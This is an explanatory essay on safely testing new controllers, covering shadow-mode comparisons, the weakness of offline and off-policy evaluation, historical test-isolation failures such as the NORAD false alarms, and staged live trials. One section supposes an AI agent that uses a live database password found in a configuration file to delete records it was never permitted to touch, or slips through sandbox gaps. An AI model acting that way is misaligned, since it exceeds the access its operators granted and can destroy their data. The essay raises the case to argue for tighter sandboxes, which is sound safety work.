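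The plan for moving from shadow mode to limited control is clear, but the post does not define "rare" or give counts of disagreements or false alarms. The comparison also reveals unnecessary braking better than missed braking. If the computer would have braked and a driver passed safely, the alarm was probably false. If neither braked and nothing happened, the log provides little evidence about whether the system would recognise a real obstacle.

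Later accounts describe shadow mode mainly as a source of training data. At a company event in 2019, Tesla said that its neural network was learning both when Autopilot was on and when it was off, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day Video & Dozens Of Quotes* (2019). Dynamically Typed's *Karpathy on Tesla Autopilot at CVPR'21* summarises a more detailed 2021 talk by Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI. By then Tesla had dropped radar from new cars and was using cameras alone. It ran new models in shadow mode across its fleet, and 221 hand-written triggers picked out situations that might be worth collecting. Engineers turned wrong predictions into tests, added similar examples to the training data and retrained the model. They went through this cycle seven times before the first release, and the final collection held a million ten-second videos.

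The triggers make it practical to search the output of about a million cars, but they catch only what engineers thought to look for. If a model makes a mistake that matches no trigger, the developers may never receive the recording. A random sample of driving, collected whether or not a trigger fires, would help developers find such mistakes and estimate how common they are.

Tesla relies on other evidence when it asks regulators for permission. *Article 39*, a public dashboard supporting Tesla's application for European approval of its supervised self-driving system, lists eight studies in its overview, on subjects such as collision rates, lane changes, driver fatigue and fixed test routes in six European cities. The overview describes none of them as a shadow-mode comparison. Most of the evidence comes from cars that the system was driving under a person's supervision, so it includes the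 effects of the system's own actions. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide figures do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, and that drivers may choose to switch the system on in easier conditions. A shadow run would avoid the bias from drivers' choices, because the new software can compute a decision on every trip, whoever is driving.

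## What shadow-mode agreement does and does not prove

A shadow run tests a new system only in situations that the old system brought about. When the two disagree, engineers can see what happened after the old system acted, but not what would have happened if the new one had acted instead. Statisticians call this unobserved outcome a counterfactual.

This matters little for a program that reads X-rays, because its answers don't change the next patient's X-ray. But it does matter for a program that steers a car, because its steering changes what the car's cameras record a second later.

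Perfect agreement would be strong evidence even for the car. If the new system always gave the same commands as the old one, the car would follow the same path and meet the same situations. But engineers usually want a new system because it does something differently, so they have to allow some disagreement.

### A controller that passes and then fails

Suppose a truck is reversing with a trailer. If the trailer is slightly off its intended line, it drifts further off unless someone corrects the steering. Let *x* be its distance from the line in metres and *u* the controller's correction. In a simplified model, the distance at the next step is

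1.2*x* + *u*,

plus a disturbance of up to 0.05 metres from bumps in the road. The live controller applies *u* = −0.7*x*. This leaves half the deviation at each step, and the trailer stays within 0.1 metres of the line.

The candidate applies only −0.1*x*. In shadow mode it receives the position of a trailer that the live controller is steering, so its command differs from the live one by 0.6*x*, or at most 0.06 metres. The engineers set a tolerance of 0.1 metres, so the candidate passes at every step, however long the run lasts.

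When the candidate steers, the deviation grows by 10 per cent a step. Starting from 0.1 metres, with no further bumps, it reaches 0.1 × 1.1^50, or about 11.7 metres, after 50 steps, though a real trailer would have folded against the truck long before that.

A controller that did nothing would also have passed, because its command would have differed from the live controller's by at most 0.07. The test is easy because the live controller keeps the trailer where it needs little correction. The better the live controller is, the less we can learn about the new one from a fixed tolerance.

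A tolerance proportional to the live command would have caught this fault. A candidate that kept every command within 10 per cent of the live one would leave between 43 and 57 per cent of the deviation at each step, which is stable. But a rule this strict would reject many improvements, and the run would still cover only deviations of up to 0.1 metres.

Engineers might try to predict the candidate's behaviour by fitting a model of the trailer to the log. But at least two models fit equally well:

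| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Next distance | 1.2*x* + *u* | 0.85*x* + 0.5*u* |
| With the live controller | 0.5*x* | 0.5*x* |
| With the candidate | 1.1*x*, so the deviation grows | 0.8*x*, so the deviation shrinks |

The live controller always gives the same command at the same position, so the log contains no information about what a different command would have done there.

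### How small errors compound

Researchers have studied this problem in imitation learning, the training of a controller to copy an expert from recordings. They can measure how often the controller differs from the expert in the recorded situations. A shadow run produces the same kind of figure, with the old system as the expert.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case. If the controller makes a mistake with probability *ε* at each step in the situations the expert encounters, and the penalty for a single step is at most 1, its total penalty over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*.

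The number of mistakes can grow with the square of the run's length because the controller may be unable to recover from its first one. According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), if the chance of a mistake at each step is *ε*, the chance that the first comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1), and a controller that cannot recover gets that step and all later ones wrong. If it agrees with the expert 99.99 per cent of the time, it gets an average of 0.5 steps wrong in a run of 100, but about 48 in a run of 1,000. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would average 0.01 and 0.1 wrong steps. The paper proves that no learning method can avoid this quadratic growth without further assumptions.

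Mistakes are easier to recover from in many real tasks. Ross and colleagues show that the total penalty for mistakes grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert could get back on course within a few steps of any mistake. But that calculation requires the error rate to be measured in situations the controller itself reaches. Their training method, DAgger, collects these situations by letting the controller act and recording what the expert would have done. They tried it in two video games, where crashes are harmless, but using it with a real truck would require letting the candidate controller steer.

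Steering angles and other continuous commands make the problem worse, because a candidate hardly ever matches the expert exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially, as they do with the trailer. If the plant may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can rule out such growth.

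Errors can grow exponentially even in a plant that settles down by itself, because the learned controller can destabilise it. In one simulation of such a plant, doing nothing caused larger errors at first but eventually worked better than any of the trained controllers. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple copying can work well if the recordings cover a wide enough range of situations. This is a reason for a shadow run to include difficult days, when the old controller strays further from its target.

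### How well offline scores predict driving

Driving researchers often score a model by comparing its output with recorded driving. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested how well such scores predict what happens when the model drives. They ran 82 models in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Each model's driving score combined the share of the route it completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

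Two offline measures favoured in earlier research had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. The best existing measure reached about 0.61. Aich and colleagues then gave more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain. To estimate the uncertainty, they ran the model repeatedly with random parts of its network switched off and measured how much the output varied. This raised the correlation to 0.69, but the measure still accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in driving scores.

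The match is weak partly because recorded driving is nearly all uneventful, and partly because distance from the human driver's path is a poor measure of danger. Two models may each plan a path 3 metres from the driver's, one into an empty lane and the other into a car. Aich and colleagues also cite a model that used no camera images and still scored competitively in an offline ranking.

The 82 models were variants of one design, so the figures may not apply to other designs. On small real vehicles, the uncertainty-weighted measure worked best in short staged tests, but on longer outdoor routes the plain error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better. Offline scores can help a developer choose which of several models to try first, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model is safe.

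### Reweighting the old system's results

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new system would have done from the results in the old system's log. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions, and it may leave some choices to chance. The basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to cases in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would be likely to do. If case *i* had the result *r*ᵢ, the estimate for *n* cases is

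(*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ) / *n*,

where each weight *w* is the probability of the logged action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one.

For example, an online shop might offer a discount to a random 20 per cent of its customers and want to know what would happen if everyone got it. Customers who were offered the discount get a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and the rest get 0. If 200 of 1,000 customers were offered the discount and 60 of those bought something, the estimate is that 60 × 5 / 1,000, or 30 per cent, of customers would buy.

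Reweighting a log works only if the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. The trailer's live controller always gives the same command at a given position, so engineers cannot reweight its log to evaluate the candidate.

For a sequence of decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. The variance of this weight can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, a problem known as the "curse of horizon" (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*).

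Even a moderate change of policy can cause this. Suppose the shop decides at random, separately at each visit, whether to offer a customer a discount, and the new policy would raise the chance of a discount from 20 to 40 per cent. The ratio for one visit is 2 with a probability of 0.2, and 0.75 with a probability of 0.8. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is 1.25. The variance of the weight over *T* visits is therefore 1.25^*T* − 1, which is about 70,000 for 50 visits. Most weights are then close to zero and a few are very large, so the estimate depends on a handful of customers.

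Medical data shows how quickly usable cases run out. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues used records from 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to evaluate a program that chose treatments. Every four hours, up to 20 times per patient, the program chose one of 25 treatment combinations. It always made the same choice for patients in the same condition, so a patient's record counted toward the estimate only if the doctors had made the same choice as the program every time. The spread of the unadjusted estimates was many orders of magnitude larger than the range of possible results.

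The program also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died. There were no comparable untreated patients, so the program rated minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried, above treatments with known poor outcomes.

Some statistical methods have less extreme weights but rely on further assumptions. One estimates how often the new policy would reach each state, instead of multiplying ratios along the whole history. Yin and colleagues show that its squared error grows with only the square or cube of the number of steps, provided there are few possible states and the old policy covered those the new one would reach. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that two other popular refinements don't always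 reduce the variance.

Another option is to fit a model that predicts the long-term result of each decision. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, did this for 44,894 Korean stroke patients because reweighting left an effective sample of only about 94, even with just two decisions per patient. The new policy appeared better than the doctors' choices (*p* = 0.0002), but the outcome measure partly reflected how ill the patients had been on arrival. After Rhee corrected for this, the advantage shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant.

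### Continuing the story in simulation

Testers can also simulate what would have happened if the new system had acted. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, did this for its test drives around Phoenix in 2019, in which the software drove but a trained operator could take over. After a takeover, as in a shadow run, a person was driving and the software's choices had no effect.

In the procedure described in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), Waymo started a simulation from the car's position and speed just before the takeover and fed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. If it did, Waymo replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.

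The last step prevents false collisions. Suppose the software slows down for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so in the recording that car seems to run into the slower simulated one. If the real car had stayed slow, the driver would probably have braked.

More than 99.9 per cent of takeovers resulted in no contact when simulated. Over 6.1 million miles, Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones, none of them likely to cause severe injuries. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than half the total. Schwall and colleagues nevertheless call such simulations "informative, but not definitive". The simulations cover only a few seconds, and each model of a person produces a single reaction, although real reaction times vary.

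*VP-AutoTest* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, "parallel deduction", to identify unnecessary takeovers. In its example, an automated car was turning left at a T-junction when the safety driver took over and let an oncoming car pass. The simulation continued from that moment with the software in control. The automated car completed the turn first, and the oncoming car slowed down for it. The conclusion that the takeover was unnecessary depends on how readily the simulated driver gives way. If simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, a dangerous turn will look safe.

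Cui and colleagues compared their platform with real drives in five kinds of traffic. The movements matched closely, with correlations of at least 0.985, but the platform's vehicles oscillated more, partly because of delays and simplified vehicle models. In another test, a real car braked more gently than it had in simulation, and a second automated car made an unexpected emergency stop in the middle of a junction.

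With the trailer, the result would depend on which of the two models the engineers put into the simulator and on where they started the runs. No disagreement exceeded the tolerance, so if they simulated only disagreements that large, they would never run a simulation. They should therefore start some runs at random moments and let each one continue long enough for a slow fault to develop, since the trailer's deviation takes about seven steps to double.

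### Letting the new system influence events

Shadow mode also cannot show how people will respond to the new system, such as whether doctors will trust it too much or ignore it.

In advisory use, a person sees the new system's suggestions and decides whether to follow them. *High Time for Pathology AI* reports a controlled study in which three pathologists searched 167 slide images for breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Their average detection rate was 81.2 per cent without AI and 93.2 per cent with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The average time per slide fell from 129 to 58 seconds. The study doesn't prove that a laboratory would save time overall, because checking false alarms also takes time. If one slide in ten needed 12 minutes of extra work, the 71 seconds saved per slide would disappear.

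Live advice also produces biased results, because people choose which suggestions to follow. If doctors follow the system mainly in mild cases, those patients will tend to do well even if the advice is poor. If they reject its dangerous suggestions, we can learn little from the results about how it would perform alone. And no one has time to consider advice from a controller that acts many times a second.

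Small randomised live trials avoid the selection problem because chance determines which cases the new system handles. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, argue that developers should judge medical AI by its effect on patients. They recommend silent trials and off-policy evaluation as preparation for randomised trials. Randomised trials are expensive, and some people in them receive the worse of the two options.

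Engineers can sometimes use randomisation without giving the candidate control. The trailer's live controller could add a random nudge of 0.02 metres to the left or right to each command. The trailer would then stay within 0.14 metres of its line, instead of 0.1. The average next positions after left and right nudges differ by 0.04 metres in the first model and 0.02 metres in the second. After enough steps to average out the bumps, the engineers could tell which model was correct, and then calculate that the candidate would lose control of the trailer.

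## Keeping tests from acting on the live system

A shadow run is harmless only while the new controller's commands do not reach the live system. Isolation is the set of barriers that block those commands and keep test data away from the people and machines controlling that system. A desktop simulation needs little isolation, but tests from shadow mode upwards need more because they share data, networks and often staff with live operation.

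Isolation can fail in four ways, any of which could affect the water company with the new pump controller. Operators may mistake test data for real data and shut down a healthy pump because of a simulated fault on the control-room screen. A test command may reach the real pump. Test code or settings may stay in the live system after the trial, for example if an engineer forgets to turn a low-water alarm back on. Finally, operators who know a test is under way may dismiss a real burst main as part of the test.

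### A simulated attack on live screens

Some of the best-documented failures come from the US missile warning system. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) collected satellite and radar data at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, and its computers sent warnings to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and to the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that these three posts also received some data directly from the sensors that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

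On 9 November 1979, a simulated attack meant for a test appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident to President Carter in a report that Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell immediately that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedures. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none. Brown reported that it took less than six minutes to establish that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

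By then the test data had caused ten fighters to take off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, though without the president on board, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which introduces a set of declassified documents. An aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 incoming missiles, then called again to report 2,200. In a memoir, the former defense secretary Robert Gates recalls Brzezinski saying that the all-clear came one minute before he intended to call the president.

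Accounts of the cause differ. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone had loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion and says that software simulating an attack was testing NORAD's computers when its output inexplicably passed into the regular display. Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, reports that testers ran the simulation on the operational system instead of an off-line backup. But it also reports that US nuclear forces began to prepare, which Brown's report contradicts.

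The best evidence is a letter by NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), summarising a four-month investigation. The investigators could not reproduce the failure, and Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both were at fault.

### Why NORAD tested on live equipment

After the alarm, Senator Gary Hart asked why NORAD allowed testing on its operational computers. Briefers told him that NORAD had already recommended a separate computer for testing but had been turned down for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive. Travaglini (2023) describes a similar refusal in 1974, after which the development work took place in a partitioned section of the same network.

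The system was also in use before it was finished, so engineers had to keep testing new software on a system the country already relied on. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions. The date for initial operating capability had slipped from 1976 to 1981.

After the alarm, NORAD got its $16 million test facility, which Hart and Goldwater describe as physically and electrically separate from Cheyenne Mountain. The approvals took less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18, and the facility began limited work in September 1980.

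Until then, NORAD had to rely on procedures. As an immediate remedy, Brown forbade anyone to connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more failures the following March. On 5 March, a radar station that was not yet in service mistook a simulated target for a real one and reported it to NORAD. The next day, during a test of the satellite system, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and test data went out as real.

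For the satellite test, NORAD had given 72 hours' notice, switched on lights that marked the test, and kept a voice line open to all users. Everyone concerned knew immediately what had happened. No forces reacted on either day. The precautions did not keep test data out of the live system, but on 6 March they gave people a good reason not to act on it.

### A line check that looked like an attack warning

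The next false alarms came from messages that NORAD continuously sent to the other command posts to check that the communication lines worked. Hart and Goldwater explain that these messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in the multiplexer, the device that assembled the messages, replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. A message that should have shown 000 missiles could show 002 or 200.

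NORAD staff could not see the false numbers because, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), data reached their own screens by another route. NORAD also had no display of what it was sending to the other posts.

The fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the backup centre's showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, 18 seconds later, 200. Within two minutes, SAC had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared but soon showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after that day's first false reading, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already hit their targets.

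Hart and Goldwater report that the officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and each command post's screen showed a different attack. The duty officer at the Pentagon still called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, to close the incident. Such a conference also sets off protective measures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

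The research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) finds no reasonable explanation for the conference and concludes that checklists can too easily override judgement. The timing supports this criticism because, according to one official chronology, NORAD judged the data false about nine minutes before the conference began.

NORAD then tried to reproduce the fault. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records that engineers installed a "software trap" for the error and restored the computers to their 3 June configuration. But the computers were still sending messages to the live command posts. On 6 June the false warnings returned, the trap did not stop them, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

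In this case, the engineers had put a suspect configuration into the live system to study it. Afterwards NORAD switched to a standby computer with completely different hardware and software. If it had switched before the experiment and disconnected the suspect equipment from the command posts, the bomber crews could have stayed in their quarters, but the standby lacked some of the displays for assessing an attack in detail.

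A contractor's analysis identified the faulty chip as the cause, and it explains most of what happened. But Brown told the president in July that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces points out that random 2s also don't explain the 9,000 missiles on 28 May or a display of six missiles on 6 June. The message format was a mistake whichever part failed, because one wrong digit could turn a routine message into an attack warning.

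NORAD changed the line check to a format with no missile numbers. It added an alarm for any outgoing attack warning and a screen showing what the other command posts received. Under most conditions, SAC's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

NORAD also added error checks to its messages. In a very simple check, the sender adds up the digits and attaches the last digit of the total. For 000 this is 0. If a fault changes the message to 002, the receiver calculates 2 instead of 0 and rejects the message. Five false 2s in a longer message would add 10 to the total and leave its last digit unchanged, so the check would miss them. NORAD used a cyclic redundancy check, which attaches the remainder from dividing the message by a fixed divisor and detects far more combinations of errors.

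The check digit also has to be calculated before a fault can alter the message. If the multiplexer had inserted the 2s first and then calculated the check digit, the digit would have matched the false message. NORAD therefore also added programs that follow each message throughout its preparation and confirm that the output matches the input.

### Drills with real consequences

In 1992, the U.S. aircraft carrier Saratoga and the Turkish destroyer Muavenet were on opposing sides in a NATO exercise. According to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Aketepe v. United States* (1996), the two sides had orders to seek out and destroy each other using only simulated attacks. Less than five minutes after a new phase of the exercise began at midnight on 2 October, the Saratoga fired two real missiles, and both hit the Muavenet. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile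 Firing Mishap* quotes the response to the report of the launch: "I never said that this was real world, it's an exercise". The launcher was loaded and working, so keeping the attack simulated depended on everyone understanding the orders in the same way.

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 began with a drill during a shift change. According to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*, there had been a miscommunication about the drill, and the day supervisor was in the wrong place. The drill message contained "this is not a drill" but also repeated "exercise" three times. Maui Now reports that the warning officer who sent the alert described hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigators had only a written statement from the officer, so they could not fully evaluate this account.

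The officer's belief would have done little harm if the software had made a real alert hard to send. But according to an FCC adviser quoted by RallyPoint, staff used the same interface for test and live alerts, choosing a prepared message from a menu. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) found that the agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alert was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction to the phones and broadcasters that had carried it. The agency decided to require a second person to confirm each alert. Preparing a correction before the drill might have shortened the delay.

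### Agents that can look for another way

A pump controller has a few known outputs, and engineers can block them all. An AI agent may be able to run commands, search files and use any password it finds, so nobody can list in advance everything it might do. Suppose an agent is told to clear out a test database and finds the live database's password in a configuration file. If it uses that password, it may delete live records that the developers never gave it permission to touch.

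Developers usually run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment with restricted access to everything outside it. A sandbox can still have gaps, such as a network connection someone forgot to close.

Developers should close these gaps even if the agent usually doesn't use them. If an agent used such a gap in 3 per cent of runs, it would have a 46 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent runs.

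### Building the barrier

The pump test is safest if the new controller has no path for sending commands to the live system. The company can copy the live data through a one-way optical link, with only a transmitter on the live side and only a receiver on the test side. A software setting that blocks the controller's commands is weaker, because one mistaken change can reverse it. If the test needs the real command cable, a physical interlock such as a key switch can disconnect the pump whenever the test controller is plugged in, regardless of what the software does.

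The test system should also have its own passwords and keys, so that the live pump will reject the test controller's commands if someone connects the networks by mistake. For an AI agent, this means keeping live credentials out of every file it can reach. The agent can practise on a copy of the live data.

Test messages need a mark that equipment along the way cannot remove. A label in a separate field may disappear when a program converts the message to another format. It is safer to sign test messages with a test key and have the live pump accept only commands signed with the live key. The pump then rejects a test command even if its signature is lost.

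Alarms need a different default, because a control room that ignored every alarm without a valid live signature could miss a real burst main if the message was damaged. It should treat such an alarm as possibly real and check it against another sensor. SAC started its bombers' engines on ambiguous warnings for a similar reason. The bombers had only minutes to escape, and SAC could shut the engines down again if the warning was false.

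Staff should know when a drill starts and ends, and they need an agreed phrase for a real emergency that nobody uses in the drill. The Hawaiian drill message included the words that should have identified a real attack. But announcing a drill makes it a poorer test of how people react to surprise, and it can encourage them to dismiss a real event. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first. An open voice line to all participants helps them avoid mistaking a drill for a real event, or a real event for a drill.

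The company should test the barrier before relying on it. With the real pump disconnected, engineers can send harmless commands from the test side and check that each one fails. They should test each layer with the others open, because otherwise a working firewall could hide the fact that the pump accepts test keys. If each command has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 attempts with none getting through, the company can be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below 1 per cent, but only for the routes and kinds of command it tried. It should repeat the test after any change to the network.

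According to Smith, the unit that has controlled tests at Cheyenne Mountain since 1980 sets up about 150 test configurations a year, keeps all participants on a conference call, and has had no such incident. By a similar calculation, ten years without an incident at that rate would put the risk of one below about 1 in 500 for each configuration, if the record is complete and the risk stays constant.

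### Realism and shared parts

More realistic tests usually share more with the live system. NORAD's off-site facility did the same work as the computers in Cheyenne Mountain, so engineers could test software there without alarming the command posts, but it did not contain the faulty chip. A test must include the actual equipment to study a fault in it, and the actual operators to find out whether they can cope with a flood of warnings.

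One compromise is for the test and the live system to use the same parts at different times. Engineers can take a real computer out of service, disconnect its outputs, test it, and check its settings before they reconnect it. The live system has less backup during the test. If the water company tests on its standby controller for ten hours, and the main controller fails on average once every 1,000 hours, there is about a 1 per cent chance that the main one will fail during the test. The company can reduce the consequences by filling the tank beforehand and keeping someone at the pump who can run it by hand.

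## Running limited live trials

In a limited live trial, engineers let some of the new controller's commands reach the live system, so its faults can do real damage. They therefore limit the share of cases it handles, the conditions it runs in, or how long it runs before a person or a proven controller takes over. Many trials combine several of these limits.

### Four ways to limit a trial

A canary release limits the share of cases that a new version handles. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, followed by an evaluation. A software company might send 5 per cent of its traffic to the new version and compare the results with those from the old one.

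Envelope expansion limits the conditions of a trial. Test pilots first fly a new aircraft well inside its expected range of speeds and altitudes, then move outwards in small steps. For example, the damping of a wing vibration might be 8 per cent at 200 knots, 6 per cent at 250 and 4 per cent at 300. If the trend continues, damping will reach zero at 400 knots, so the crew can stop well short of that speed.

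Software rarely gives such a warning. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that software failures come from particular combinations of events rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. For example, the sliding table with the 16-bit overflow would pass every trial up to 32.76 mm and run the wrong way at 32.77 mm.

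A safety pilot or driver can watch the new system and take over if it makes a mistake. An automatic monitor can do the same job. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a design for automated cars in which one channel proposes a movement and a second checks it. If the checker rejects the proposal, a simpler fallback channel can take control.

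The monitor has to switch to the proven controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose the truck from the shadow-mode example can correct its trailer by at most 0.5 metres per step. From a deviation of *x* metres, the proven controller can bring the next deviation down to 1.2*x* − 0.5, plus up to 0.05 for bumps. The next deviation is certain to be smaller than *x* only if *x* is below 2.25. But the new controller may make one more move before the handover, at worst 0.5 metres in the wrong direction. The deviation after that move, up to 1.2*x* + 0.55, is certain to stay below 2.25 only if *x* is below about 1.4 metres, so the monitor has to switch at that point. Engineers can calculate this limit without knowing how the new controller works.

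The failure rates of the controller and the monitor can be multiplied only if their failures are independent. If the controller fails in one case in 1,000 and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying gives a combined rate of one in a million. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for every program. Suppose all the failures happen in fog, which makes up 1 per cent of cases, and that in fog the controller and the monitor each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Each still fails in one case in 1,000 overall, but they fail together in one in 10,000, 100 times the multiplied rate.

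### From the limit to the way back

Suppose a payment company wants to try a new program that decides which card payments to refuse as fraudulent. The company first limits the trial, perhaps to payments below €200 from a random 1 per cent of customers. It should assign customers, rather than individual payments, to the new program. Otherwise, a customer whose payment the new program refused might try again, and the old program would then receive a payment caused by that refusal.

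The company next decides what will stop the trial. It has to count errors separately for each version. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of the traffic, so the overall error rate rises by 1 percentage point, which engineers might not notice. If a trial lasts 30 minutes but the alarm measures errors per hour, errors from before the trial can set it off. Google recommends absolute limits as well as a comparison between versions, because the two versions may share a database, in which case a bad trial can slow both down.

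Someone on duty must be able to stop the trial without asking for permission, and the stop switch must work even if the new program has frozen. An automatic stop is faster, but a person may notice a problem that nobody thought to measure, such as a series of calls from confused customers.

Finally, the old system has to be ready to take over again, although even an instant switch won't undo what the new system has already done. The payment company can keep the old program running with enough capacity for all customers, which takes extra computers but means that switching back only requires redirecting traffic. The company should also rehearse switching back, because the new program may have saved records in a format that the old one can't read. A pump's old controller needs an up-to-date record of the pump's speed, or it may jerk the pump when it takes over.

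### What a small share saves

Suppose the company handles a million payments a day, and the new program would wrongly refuse 0.5 per cent of them. The alarm goes off after 20 wrong refusals, and staff then need two hours to restore the old program.

| | 1% trial | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals per hour | About 2 | About 208 |
| Time until the alarm | 9.6 hours | 6 minutes |
| Wrong refusals before the alarm | 20 | 20 |
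| Wrong refusals in the next two hours | About 4 | About 417 |
| Total | About 24 | About 437 |

The trial reduces the harm by a factor of 18, rather than the 100 expected from its size. A small trial limits the harm after detection, but it also takes longer to detect the fault. If the old program could be restored instantly, both columns would end at 20 and the trial would not reduce the harm. Cutting the trial to 0.1 per cent would prevent fewer than four more wrong refusals, but the alarm would take four days.

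In Google's simple model, harm is proportional to the share of traffic, assuming that a fault takes as long to detect in a trial as in a full release. This assumption is reasonable when faults come to light after a fixed time. If nobody had noticed the wrong refusals until customers complained at the end of a 30-day month, the trial would have caused 1,500 of them and the full release 150,000. Small trials are therefore most useful when harm is slow to appear or slow to stop.

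If a single bad outcome could kill someone, an alarm that goes off only after 20 bad outcomes is unacceptable. The trial then needs an earlier signal, such as hard braking or a near miss.

The security company CrowdStrike learned the value of releasing updates in stages in July 2024. Its software on customers' computers receives frequent data files describing new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that one type of file had 21 fields, but the program reading it supplied only 20 values. The company's tests and the first several live releases all had a wildcard in the last field, so the program never tried to read the missing 21st value. On 19 July a new file required that value, and the program read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. About 8.5 million systems crashed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

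If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to a random 1 per cent of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company now releases such files to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. The earlier successes in live use were no evidence about the 21st field, and the crashes showed that a data file needs a trial as much as a new program does.

### What a run without failures proves

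The calculation for testing a barrier also applies to a live trial. After *n* independent runs without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting the chance of such a clean record, (1 − *p*)^*n*, to 5 per cent and taking natural logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credit this rule to Hanley and give it for *n* above 30. They recommend it to surgeons who report operations with no deaths or complications.

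After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is again 1 per cent. At a million payments a day, that could still mean 10,000 failures a day, so 300 clean runs are weak evidence at this scale. To support a target of one failure in a million, the company would need 3 million clean runs, which would take 300 days because its 1 per cent trial handles 10,000 payments a day.

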